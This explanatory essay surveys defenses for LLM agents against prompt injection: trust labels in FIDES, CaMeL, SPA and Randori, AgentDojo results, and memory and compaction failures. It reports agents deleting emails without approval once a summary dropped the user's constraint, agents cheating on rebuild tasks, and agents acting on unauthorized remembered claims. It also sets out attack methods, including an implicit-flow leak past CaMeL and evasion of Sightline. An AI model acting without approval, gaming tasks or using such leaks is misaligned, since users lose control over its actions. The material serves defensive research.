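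Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. The main model can open a variable, which lowers the label of its context, or send the variable to a quarantined model. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable with the joined label. An email could trick the quarantined model into returning an empty summary, but could not make it call a tool. Simon Willison proposed this division of labor as the "dual-LLM pattern".

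FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting, the quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model opens only that answer. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can allow the agent to act on an untrusted yes or no while still rejecting untrusted free text. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still do damage if it determines whether a payment is approved. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their experiments because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

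### How CaMeL and SPA fix the plan first

In FIDES, the main model chooses each step after the previous one has finished. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, the main model instead writes a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a quarantined model interprets documents and tool results while the program runs, but cannot change the program.

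Each value in CaMeL carries metadata that records where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy for this metadata, and the policy can be more specific than "trusted" or "untrusted". For example, a policy could require the payee's account number to come from the company's records. The protection depends on someone having written every policy correctly.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put his own account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent follows exactly the steps the user wanted and pays the attacker, even if the invoice contains no hostile instructions.

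SPA, designed by Girrens and Wang, combines a fixed plan with labels that last from one request to the next. The main model writes its plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops. SPA calculates the labels for the whole plan before running any of it and rejects the plan if any tool call fails its test. The model gets no second attempt, because feedback from rejected plans could help it arrive at an unsafe plan that passes.

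After each request, SPA stores every result's value, label, and description. On Tuesday, the model receives only a description, such as "payment details from the Acme invoice". The plan can retrieve the value when it runs, but the value comes back with Monday's label, so SPA would reject the payment.

SPA can also hide the tool descriptions from the model. The model then plans with imaginary tools based on the request, and SPA tries to match them to real ones. In tests, about three quarters of runs failed because SPA found no match.

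### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a prompt-injection benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Attackers' instructions are hidden in the data the agent reads. All three designs have results on it, but the CaMeL results here come from *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), in which Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks only.

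| Design and model | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 (banking only) | 67% | 38% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

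In the first two rows, the task figures are simple averages over the four settings, and the attack figures exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged that AgentDojo had miscounted. The models differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. Within each row, the label checks stopped every attack that had succeeded without them, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

Hiding text makes tasks harder for the model even when no check blocks anything. When neither agent used label checks, FIDES completed about 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. The Microsoft paper's introduction reports a much smaller loss, 6.3%, without naming the model. When both agents used checks, FIDES completed 8 points more, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Many of its failures with GPT-4o came from mixing up variables or making unnecessary calls, which better models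 should do less often.

Better models won't recover every lost task, because some losses are intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Similarly, about 53% of SPA's runs with checks ended in a rejected plan, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

For SPA, the checks removed four successful attacks out of 949, all on one banking task, and lowered the share of tasks completed by 24 points. The benefit may look small partly because AgentDojo isn't a demanding test of labels added to a fixed plan. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set require a tool call or file read that would not appear in a plan for the user's task. A fixed plan generally defeats those attacks without labels, so the other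 47 combinations are a better test of whether labels help.

There is even less evidence about attacks that wait in storage. Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests and ran them with the same attack. Label checks reduced the task completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they turned off the checks and showed stored values directly to the model, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that this attack is a weak test of delayed injection. The case that SPA would protect Tuesday's payment therefore rests mainly on its design.

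The FIDES test also had an advantage that a company would lack. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which gave them a clear baseline. The accounting company can't label fields this way because it has no list of where attackers will write.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value or computes something from it. An implicit flow occurs when a value affects what the program does next. In Denning's example, an assignment reveals something about that value even when the assignment doesn't run.

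Garby and colleagues show how CaMeL can miss a leak. Suppose a bank balance is secret and a program must not reveal anything about it by email. CaMeL blocks a direct attempt, such as "if the balance is above the threshold, send an email". But when a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL marks as secret only the variables that change in the branch it runs. The program below, a version of an example from the 1970s, exploits this with two extra variables, *rich* and *tmp*.

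| Instruction | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
| Set *rich* and *tmp* to true | both are public | both are public |
| If the balance is high, set *tmp* to false | *tmp* is false and secret | *tmp* stays true and public |
| If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false | skipped, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and stays public |
| If *rich* is true, send the email | the email goes out | no email |

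The recipient learns whether the balance is high, even though *rich* is never labeled secret. An integrity label would fail in the same way. If the condition were "the page recommends the package" and the final action were to install it, the page would control the installation through a variable marked as trusted.

An attacker can't simply insert this program, because CaMeL's main model writes the code before it sees untrusted data. The example shows a gap in the tracking but isn't evidence that attackers are using it. Garby and colleagues describe another leak that makes the gap more worrying. CaMeL can retry a run that a policy has blocked, but it doesn't track labels in the loop that controls retries. Whether a run was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs could reveal the rest.

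FIDES deliberately leaves out some implicit flows and guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If two databases differ only in their secrets, explicit secrecy requires that running the same sequence of tool calls on each has effects that look the same to someone who sees only public data. That person could still learn something from which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after calling a tool that might have read a secret.

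That compromise is reasonable for an agent that makes a few calls chosen by a model in a trusted context, but less so for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because loops can turn a small leak into a large one. SPA avoids the problem in the table by restricting its language. A plan can't reassign a variable, and a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends. SPA also checks both branches in advance and adds the condition's label to every step inside them.

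### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues' own answer is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which values and the conversation with the model carry labels. The interpreter, which runs the programs, also keeps a label *pc* for the decisions that led to the current step. A step may add a message to the conversation only if

*pc* ⊑ ℓ(conversation)

where ⊑ means "may flow to". If a secret determines whether the agent sends a message, and the conversation is public, the interpreter stops the run. Marking the conversation as secret afterwards would not be enough, because the conversation would still be public in the run where the agent sent nothing.

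They proved that this tracking works for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run. Suppose two runs start with inputs that differ only in things an observer may not see. Let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome as the observer sees it, and let div(μ) and div(ν) be the chances that a run never produces an outcome, for example because a check stops it. Then

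½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ ½ ( div(μ) + div(ν) )

where the sum covers all outcomes *q*. If both programs always finish, the observer sees identical probabilities and learns nothing. If each fails to finish 2% of the time, the probability of any result can differ by at most two percentage points. The leak through blocked runs is still there, but it now has a limit. A proof checker, Lean, verified the theorems and also runs the interpreter.

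The paper presents Randori, an agent built in this language. Randori writes and repairs its plan in a simulated environment before running it on real data, so errors caused by real data can't influence the next draft. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

This comparison favors Randori more than it appears to, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its model is allowed to write exceptions into the plan that mark untrusted data as trusted. Without those exceptions, Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31, while CaMeL with its policies completed 18. Both successful attacks were on a task where the user asked the agent to make a payment based on a file that the attacker had replaced. Blocking the exception stops that attack but also prevents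 the agent from paying a legitimate bill.

### Why unused text still taints the output

Label creep is the main practical objection to these designs, and it occurs in two situations. In the first, an agent needs untrusted data for a consequential action, such as paying the amount on a bill. The label is then correct, and the company has to decide whether to allow the action. In the second, untrusted text is in the context window but doesn't affect the answer. More precise tracking can remove the label only in this second case, where it is unnecessary.

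Formally, a model's output depends on its whole context. Most language models are transformers, which move information between positions in the text through attention. Each layer has many small units called attention heads, and each head takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The standard formula gives every position the head covers a weight above zero, so even an irrelevant forum post can influence the answer.

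Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, put a limit on this influence. If a head at position *t* gives weight *a*ₜₛ to an earlier position *s*, then

‖ ∂*o*ₜ / ∂*h*ₛ ‖ ≤ *a*ₜₛ *c*ₜₛ

The left side is how strongly a small change in the information *h*ₛ at position *s* affects the head's output *o*ₜ, and *c*ₜₛ depends on the model and the text. With no attention, a small change would have no effect. But Xu and colleagues show that a tiny weight doesn't prove that the text didn't matter. They construct a head that gives an input a weight of about 0.000000002, although changing that input would reverse the answer. A larger change can increase the attention that the input gets. Heavy attention doesn't prove influence either, because another head can cancel what the first one passed on.

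Other obvious tests can miss an input's influence. Deleting an input and checking whether the answer changes fails if the same information appears twice. For example, the coding agent might have both the research agent's full finding and the one-sentence summary. Removing either one could leave its decision unchanged, so the test would wrongly indicate that neither had any influence. Measuring how small changes to an input affect the output's probability fails when that probability is already close to 1, because the effect shrinks toward zero even if the input determined the answer.

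### Estimating which inputs mattered

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, estimates how likely each input is to have affected a model's answer. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer, and measures how strongly each attention head attended to each input while producing the answer. A statistical classifier then turns these measurements into a score. To create the labels treated as correct in training and testing, three other language models read each prompt and answer and voted on whether the input had affected the answer.

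To set the cutoff, Sightline uses *n* examples where the input really did affect the answer, drawn from separate groups of projects. It sorts their scores from low to high and places the cutoff at the *k*-th score, where

*k* = ⌊ α (*n* + 1) ⌋

and α is the acceptable share of misses. With 999 examples and α = 1%, *k* is 10. Inputs that score below the tenth-lowest example lose their labels. If a new example is as likely as any of the others to fall anywhere in the ranking, the chance that it falls below the cutoff is at most 10 in 1,000.

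The main test used prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source projects and four small open models. Between 12 and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious rule attached their labels unnecessarily. With α = 1%, Sightline removed 44 to 66% of these unnecessary labels and missed about 1% of real influences. A language model generated plausible reconstructions of most prompt values because the researchers could not run all the original programs.

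They also tested Sightline on 120 tool-call turns of an AgentDojo agent under attack. With α = 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. If those calls were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

Analyzing a recorded call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds, and measuring while a model writes its answer added about 2% to the time. Asking another language model about each input cost about four cents and took about 13 seconds. NeuroTaint, a tracker by Cai and colleagues, also reconstructs influences, but it works from the record of a finished run.

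Sightline doesn't show that labels would block half as many useful tasks. Most inputs in the main test did affect the output, and most of SPA's rejected plans used untrusted results directly as tool inputs. Removing unnecessary labels would help an agent that happened to read a forum post before renaming a folder, but not one that needs untrusted data for its task, such as the details of an invoice it has to pay.

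### What an estimate gives up

If the starting labels are right and the tracker covers every flow, joining all the labels guarantees that untrusted data never reaches a protected sink under a trusted label, no matter how often an attacker tries or what he writes. Using an estimate instead limits only the average number of misses, and that limit holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the cutoff.

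The AgentDojo attacks predate Sightline, so nobody designed them to evade it. An attacker can choose cases that don't resemble them. Someone who knew how Sightline worked might look for text that affects the answer but gets a low score.

Even without such an attacker, misses may cluster where they do the most harm. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues set the cutoff so that Sightline missed 5% of real influences overall, but it missed 10.1% in the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident. Those outputs could include a firm "yes, install it". Setting a separate cutoff for each confidence level kept the average miss rate within the limit at every level, though Sightline then removed somewhat fewer unnecessary labels.

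Misses also add up, because later steps treat a value that has lost its label as trusted. If each of twenty steps has an independent 1% chance of dropping a label that matters, the chance that at least one step does so is about 18%. A company could use estimated labels to decide which drafts a person should review, and keep the full joined labels for payments and releases.

Costa and colleagues describe an alternative by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs mattered, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer can't draw directly on the discarded text, even if the estimate was wrong. Hostile text could still influence which inputs the system keeps, so an implicit flow remains.

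## How summaries and memory lose the source of a claim

An estimator like Sightline removes labels deliberately. Agents also lose labels by accident when a language model rewrites their working text and the software keeps only the new version. One such rewrite is compaction, which replaces an agent's working context with a shorter summary when the context window is nearly full. Another is memory consolidation, which turns past interactions into short stored items that the agent reuses later, such as the one-sentence note about the invoice package. Either step can preserve a claim but lose the information about how far to rely on it.

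### Three ways to lose a source

Suppose the research agent's original finding was "A blog post recommends this package for scanned invoices, but nobody here has tested it." The table shows three things that can happen to it before the coding agent retrieves it.

| Failure | Text the coding agent retrieves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source is dropped | "The package reads scanned invoices reliably." | Nothing connects the claim to a web page |
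| The source is detached | "The package reads scanned invoices reliably. Our customers send scanned PDFs. Some of this comes from a blog." | The caveat survives, but the agent can't tell which claim it belongs to |
| Trust is reset | "From our notes: use this package for invoices." | The agent treats the claim as the company's own knowledge because it came from the company's own memory |

Labels can also become separated from the claims they describe. If a memory system stores one label for a whole note that combines the company's own record of what customers send with claims from a blog, the coding agent has to either distrust the record or trust the blog.

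Storing a claim in memory can raise its trust level even if every earlier step kept perfect records. Under the low-water-mark policy, the research agent drops to "web" level when it opens the page, but the next session starts again at "company" level. If the memory tool labels everything it returns as company data, reading the note doesn't lower that level, and the web page's claim is now trusted as company data. A full history in the database doesn't prevent this if the retrieval step passes on only the text.

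Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that later approvals became more likely once a claim had lost its "unverified" mark.

### What compaction leaves out

Suppose the developer tells the coding agent, at the start of a long job, not to add any package until she has approved it. Like a trust label, her instruction limits what the agent may do on a web page's recommendation, but it exists only as a sentence in the context window. If the summary omits that sentence, the agent can add a recommended package without her approval.

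Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that compaction kept on average only 17% of user constraints. They took the figure from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the loss of "side constraints", instructions about how to do a task that leave its goal unchanged. The researchers wrote 15 such constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories for each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. They then compacted the histories using several methods, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each constraint remained.

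The 17% is an average over very different results. Two methods that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost none of the constraints, while GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%. Many of the histories were several shorter conversations joined together, which may have made an instruction from the first one look irrelevant by the end. But the methods did not do much better on 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, where none kept more than 28.6%.

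The same paper tested how an agent behaves after compaction. The agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterward. The summary kept the constraint in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing.

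*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less loss in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. The 81% includes requirements for what to build, which summaries dropped only 6.2% of the time. Summaries dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. These last two groups are closest to side constraints, so the roughly 64% of them that summaries kept is a fairer comparison with the 17%. The two studies also used different models and surrounding software.

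An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but it would not find a reminder in the product's code to ask before adding a package.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a lost rule. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so part of the rise may reflect which models compact most often. Cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused it.

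Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the loss comes from rewriting the context, not from shortening it. They cite a test in which agents that replaced old tool outputs with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as agents that summarized. The test is weak evidence about constraints because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt and so could not lose the task's rules.

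A more direct remedy is to store constraints separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read each user message and copy any constraints to a list, which the software appends to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the constraints. With it, a model's answers to test questions followed the constraints 93 to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% is close to guessing.

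The small model reads only user messages, so a web page can't add a rule to the list as long as the software still has a record of who wrote what. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that coding agents that kept speaker roles as typed fields preserved the origins of messages, while agents that flattened the conversation into plain text did not.

Preserving a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will obey it. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a similar method that reinserts rules word for word after every compaction. Text claiming to supersede the rules still raised the failure rate from 0% to 17%, and adding a note that the rules came from the operator lowered it only to 10%.

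### Claims that gain authority in memory

Memory consolidation can also give a claim authority it never had, by keeping the claim and dropping its source. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse.

Their test, AuthMem-Bench, contains 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 histories of customer-service tasks. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it directly in only one of them. In the other, it comes only from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. If the invoice package were a test case, the developer would say "use this package for invoices" in the first conversation, and a web page would recommend it in the second. The same task follows both conversations, and the agent can complete it only with the remembered detail. The agent should take the action after the first conversation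 but not after the second.

Zhan and colleagues combined seven memory writers (sets of instructions for what to store) with seven language models. Most of these writers adapt instructions from products such as Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, so the results don't measure the products themselves. Another model judged whether each stored memory implied more authority than its source had.

Some unauthorized claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, 8.2% were stored with their limits intact, and the remaining 74.0% never entered memory. About two thirds of the claims that entered memory therefore gained authority.

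Mem0's "classic" instructions with GPT-5.5 formed the only combination in which no unauthorized claim gained authority. It omitted all 350 of these claims, so a memory system that stored nothing would get the same score.

A further experiment distinguished leaving claims out from storing them carefully. When the researchers told the models to keep the relevant passage, the share of unauthorized claims that entered memory rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and the share that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told the models to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the share that gained authority fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims.

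### Labels and unauthorized actions

Zhan and colleagues then gave the memories directly to agents, so that omissions could not affect the result. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| What the agent received | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
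| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the lowest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, agents acted on unauthorized claims about as often as on authorized ones, because the two memories looked the same. The general warning made agents act less often on both but didn't make them more selective. Giving every memory the lowest label in the conversation, another example of label creep, had the same drawback. Only labels attached to individual claims stopped most unauthorized actions while still allowing the authorized ones.

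A real memory system has to assign these labels itself. In a full test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and took the actions. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code turned the role of that message's author into a label. Storing these labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none.

Success on the benign tasks, in which the user had authorized the action, hardly changed, rising from 39.7% to 40.0%, a difference of one task. The rate was low partly because the memory writer had kept only 256 of the 350 authorized claims, and labels can't restore the missing ones. Missing claims also explain why the starting rate of 16.9% was so far below 50.3%. Only 139 of the unauthorized claims had entered memory, and the agent acted on 59 of those, or 42.4%.

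The zero is less certain because the 350 pairs include some that the researchers used to choose the models. On 70 pairs held back for testing, unauthorized actions fell from ten to none and successful tasks stayed at 20. Even if those 70 cases were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 4%. The agent can also ignore a label. In the controlled test, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases when it had the bare claim and the correct label.

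### Confident phrasing

Describing the source in words lowered the unauthorized-action rate by only about ten percentage points. One possible explanation, from Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), is that models respond more to how confidently a claim is phrased than to who made it.

Kwon had five models decide whether to grant access requests, using a memory that falsely described a user called Alice as an administrator. When the memory stated this as fact, every model granted 81% of the requests, a ceiling set by the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference for four models but lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a forged reference to a "system of record", all five models still granted 81%. When the memory said Alice was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0 and 40%.

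Phrasing mattered more than attribution on all five models, but the Haiku result shows that Kwon's conclusion, that agents respond to confidence and not to source, is too strong as a general rule. The choice of hedge matters too, since most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement. A note that the invoice package "reportedly" reads scans may be little safer than one without the hedge.

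Consolidating memories tends to remove hedges. In all of Kwon's attack tests, Mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark about Alice into a firm fact, while a system that stored the conversation word for word never did. Keeping the original wording preserves honest uncertainty, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who states a falsehood confidently.

A true statement can cause the same harm once it becomes outdated. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost that status, and the agent's memory didn't record the change. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It granted none when the correction appeared in the same conversation. Each figure comes from only four conversations with four requests each. A recommendation of an invoice package could become outdated in the same way if a new version stops reading scans.

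Telling the agents to distrust their memory stopped them from wrongly granting requests, but only because they passed nearly every request to a person, including those where the memory was correct. When Kwon added a company directory that the agents could check, three models decided every request correctly without passing any to a person. Kwon claims from this that only a redundant source restores the agents' ability to act on good memories and reject bad ones.

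That claim seems to conflict with AuthMem-Bench, where accurate labels also restored discrimination, but the two tests measure different things. AuthMem-Bench tests whether a claim may justify an action, which depends on who made it, and a label can record that. In Kwon's test, Alice may have stopped being an administrator since the claim was made, so someone has to check again. Kwon's directory was also correct by design, so the test doesn't cover a second source that is itself stale or poisoned.

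The second source must not derive from the first, either. If the coding agent compared the note about the invoice package with the research agent's full finding, the two would match because the note is a summary of the finding. Running the package on a sample of the company's invoices would provide an independent second source.

### A memory firewall

Neither phrasing nor labels are reliable if the model makes the final decision. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe a memory firewall that leaves the decision to ordinary code. It stores the provenance of each memory separately from its text, in fields that the memory-writing model can't change. The possible trust levels, from lowest to highest, are

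unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system

Xu and colleagues require that a claim in memory get no more authority than the least trusted observation that supports it, which they call non-amplification. This applies the weakest-link rule to each claim instead of to the whole context, so a web page doesn't lower the trust level of an unrelated fact in the same note. Shah and Kathrotia suggest limiting the effect by summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately.

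The firewall then compares the level with the risk of the proposed action. Reading requires at least "external", navigation requires "user history", and purchases, credential changes and other actions with outside effects require "user-confirmed".

When the coding agent tries to add the invoice package, the firewall looks up the memory that supplied the package's name. It finds the note, whose source is recorded as external, and blocks the call. A memory of the developer approving some other change doesn't help, because it has no connection to this package. If several memories might have supplied the name, the firewall uses the least trusted. It reads only the stored fields, so writing "confirmed by the user" in the note would have no effect. The developer can still allow the installation by confirming it in the interface, which creates a record tied to her, the package and the type of action.

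The coding agent's note keeps the trust level of the web page no matter how often an agent retrieves or rewrites it, so the coding agent can't gain confidence by rereading the note.

In one set of artificial cases, 93.3% of attacks succeeded when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories and there was no defense. With intact records, the firewall allowed no unauthorized high-risk actions in any of the tests, and confirmed benign actions still worked. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the tests counted a high-risk action as unauthorized if the user had neither requested nor confirmed it, and the firewall blocks high-risk actions that lack a recorded confirmation. The result is good evidence that the code enforces the rule, but weaker evidence of how the firewall would perform in a company whose records are incomplete or wrong.

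The guarantee depends on the platform correctly recording which channel each observation came through, whether a user really clicked "confirm", and how risky each tool is. The firewall treats missing information as untrusted, which is safe but may block legitimate work. Wrong information is more dangerous, because if the platform recorded the blog post as something the developer had written, the firewall would treat it as user history from then on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forged or mistaken platform records break the protection, and they exclude attacks that trick a real user into confirming.

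### Signed metadata on images and video

Photos and videos can also lose their provenance when a file is rewritten, even if no language model is involved. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Like a build attestation, the record contains a hash of the content. But the record is usually stored as metadata inside the file, and a website that resizes or re-encodes a photo often saves the new file without it. A screenshot loses it as well. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a photo is genuine or fake. Many cameras never attach one, ordinary uploads remove others, and a forger can strip a record that would reveal the use of an AI image generator. If genuine and fake photos are equally likely to arrive without a record, its absence doesn't change the odds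 that a photo is fake.

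## How errors spread from agent to agent

When several agents work on a task together, each one's messages become inputs for the others. A false claim can then spread through the group and return to the agent that introduced it.

Suppose a research agent wrongly tells the group that an invoice package reads scanned invoices reliably. A planning agent repeats the claim in its plan. A coding agent repeats it in a comment and adds that the package handles handwriting too, which nobody told it. A reviewing agent finds the claim in both the plan and the comment and cites them as support. When the research agent reads the review, three other agents appear to agree with it. All three got the claim from the research agent, but an agent reading the conversation may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

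Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies or relies on the claim. Quoting the claim to reject it doesn't count. They say a false consensus has formed if the share of agents that have adopted the claim stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

### An epidemic model

Xie and colleagues model this spread like that of a disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, the transmission rate. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

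*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [ 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*)) ]

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 otherwise. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one other agent.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies to

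*s*(*t*+1) ≈ [ (1 − δ) *I* + β*A* ] *s*(*t*)

where *A* is the matrix of all the *a*ᵢⱼ and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *s*(*t*) unchanged. After a few rounds, the claim grows or shrinks by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. It therefore grows if

βλ > δ

The eigenvalue λ measures how much the links between agents feed back into one another. If all five agents in a group read each other's messages, each has four sources, and λ is 4. If the five form a two-way chain, the agents at the ends have one neighbor and the others have two, and λ is about 1.73. The table shows the effect when β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5.

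| Five agents arranged as | λ | βλ | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group in which all talk to each other | 4 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| A hub exchanging messages with four workers | 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| A two-way chain | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| A one-way pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the first group amplifies the error, although the agents in all four groups are equally gullible. Even in the first group, the full equation levels off with each agent believing the claim about 31% of the time, because agents keep dropping it and picking it up again.

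The δ of 0.5 is only for illustration. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents, they got δ values between 0 and 0.025. With δ = 0.02, even the two-way chain amplifies an error once β exceeds about 0.012, so the condition hardly distinguishes one looped network from another.

The close match between the fitted curves and the observed spread is weak evidence for the model. The experiment tracked a meaningless codeword, so it measured copying more than belief. Each fit also adjusted two parameters to match only four points. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

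### What the threshold says about pipelines

Errors can spread through a one-way pipeline, even though the condition βλ > δ seems to rule this out. Such a pipeline has no loops, so its largest eigenvalue, λ, is 0 however gullible its agents are, and the condition can never hold. In tests of two frameworks (ready-made software for coordinating agents) that pass work in one direction, a planted error reached 89% of agents on average in LangChain and all of them in MetaGPT.

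The eigenvalue describes what happens when messages circulate for many rounds. A pipeline ends before then, and an error needs only one pass to reach the final product. The more useful number is the chance that the error survives every handover, which for *n* agents in a line is about

βⁿ⁻¹

An error's probability of reaching the end of a chain is the product of the probabilities at each step, like the chain's reliability. With β = 0.2, an error from the first of five agents reaches the last with a probability of only 0.0016. For attacks on a four-agent LangChain pipeline, the fitted β was 0.985, which gives a probability of 0.985³, or about 0.96, and the false claim appeared in 96.1% of the final results. These two figures aren't independent, because β was fitted to the same runs, but they show that a network with an eigenvalue of 0 can transmit nearly every error.

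The product can be too low if later agents read more than one earlier document. In MetaGPT, the reviewer sees the requirements, the design and the code, so a false claim in the requirements can reach the reviewer directly or through the design or the code. The network still has no loops, so its eigenvalue is 0.

For a pipeline, the threshold shows only that an error won't keep circulating. The threshold matters again if someone adds a loop, for example by letting the reviewer send work back to the planner.

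### Position, late correction and rollback

Xie and colleagues tested six frameworks with three or four agents each. They gave the first agent an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even though the groups included reviewers.

In CrewAI and LangGraph, which both have a central hub, an error planted in the hub spread to the whole group. An error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of the group in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the other workers received it only if the hub passed it on. A company with few resources for checking should therefore start with the agent that summarizes or assigns everyone else's work.

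The test of late correction is less informative. Correcting the error at step 2 left 1.0 rounds containing it, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The measure counts erroneous material produced before the correction, so it was bound to increase with delay. Agents may plausibly also be more likely to reject a late correction, since by then the plan, code and tests may all depend on the error, but the experiment didn't measure this.

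Xie and colleagues' rollback test is more useful. They placed a program between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it withholds the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. The program can also look up uncertain claims in a knowledge base the researchers built.

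With the strictest setting, 94% of final results were free of the planted claim, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. Without the blocking and rollback step, the figure was 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% with no defense. That version still looked for false claims and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended system, but identifying errors did little good when the messages went out anyway.

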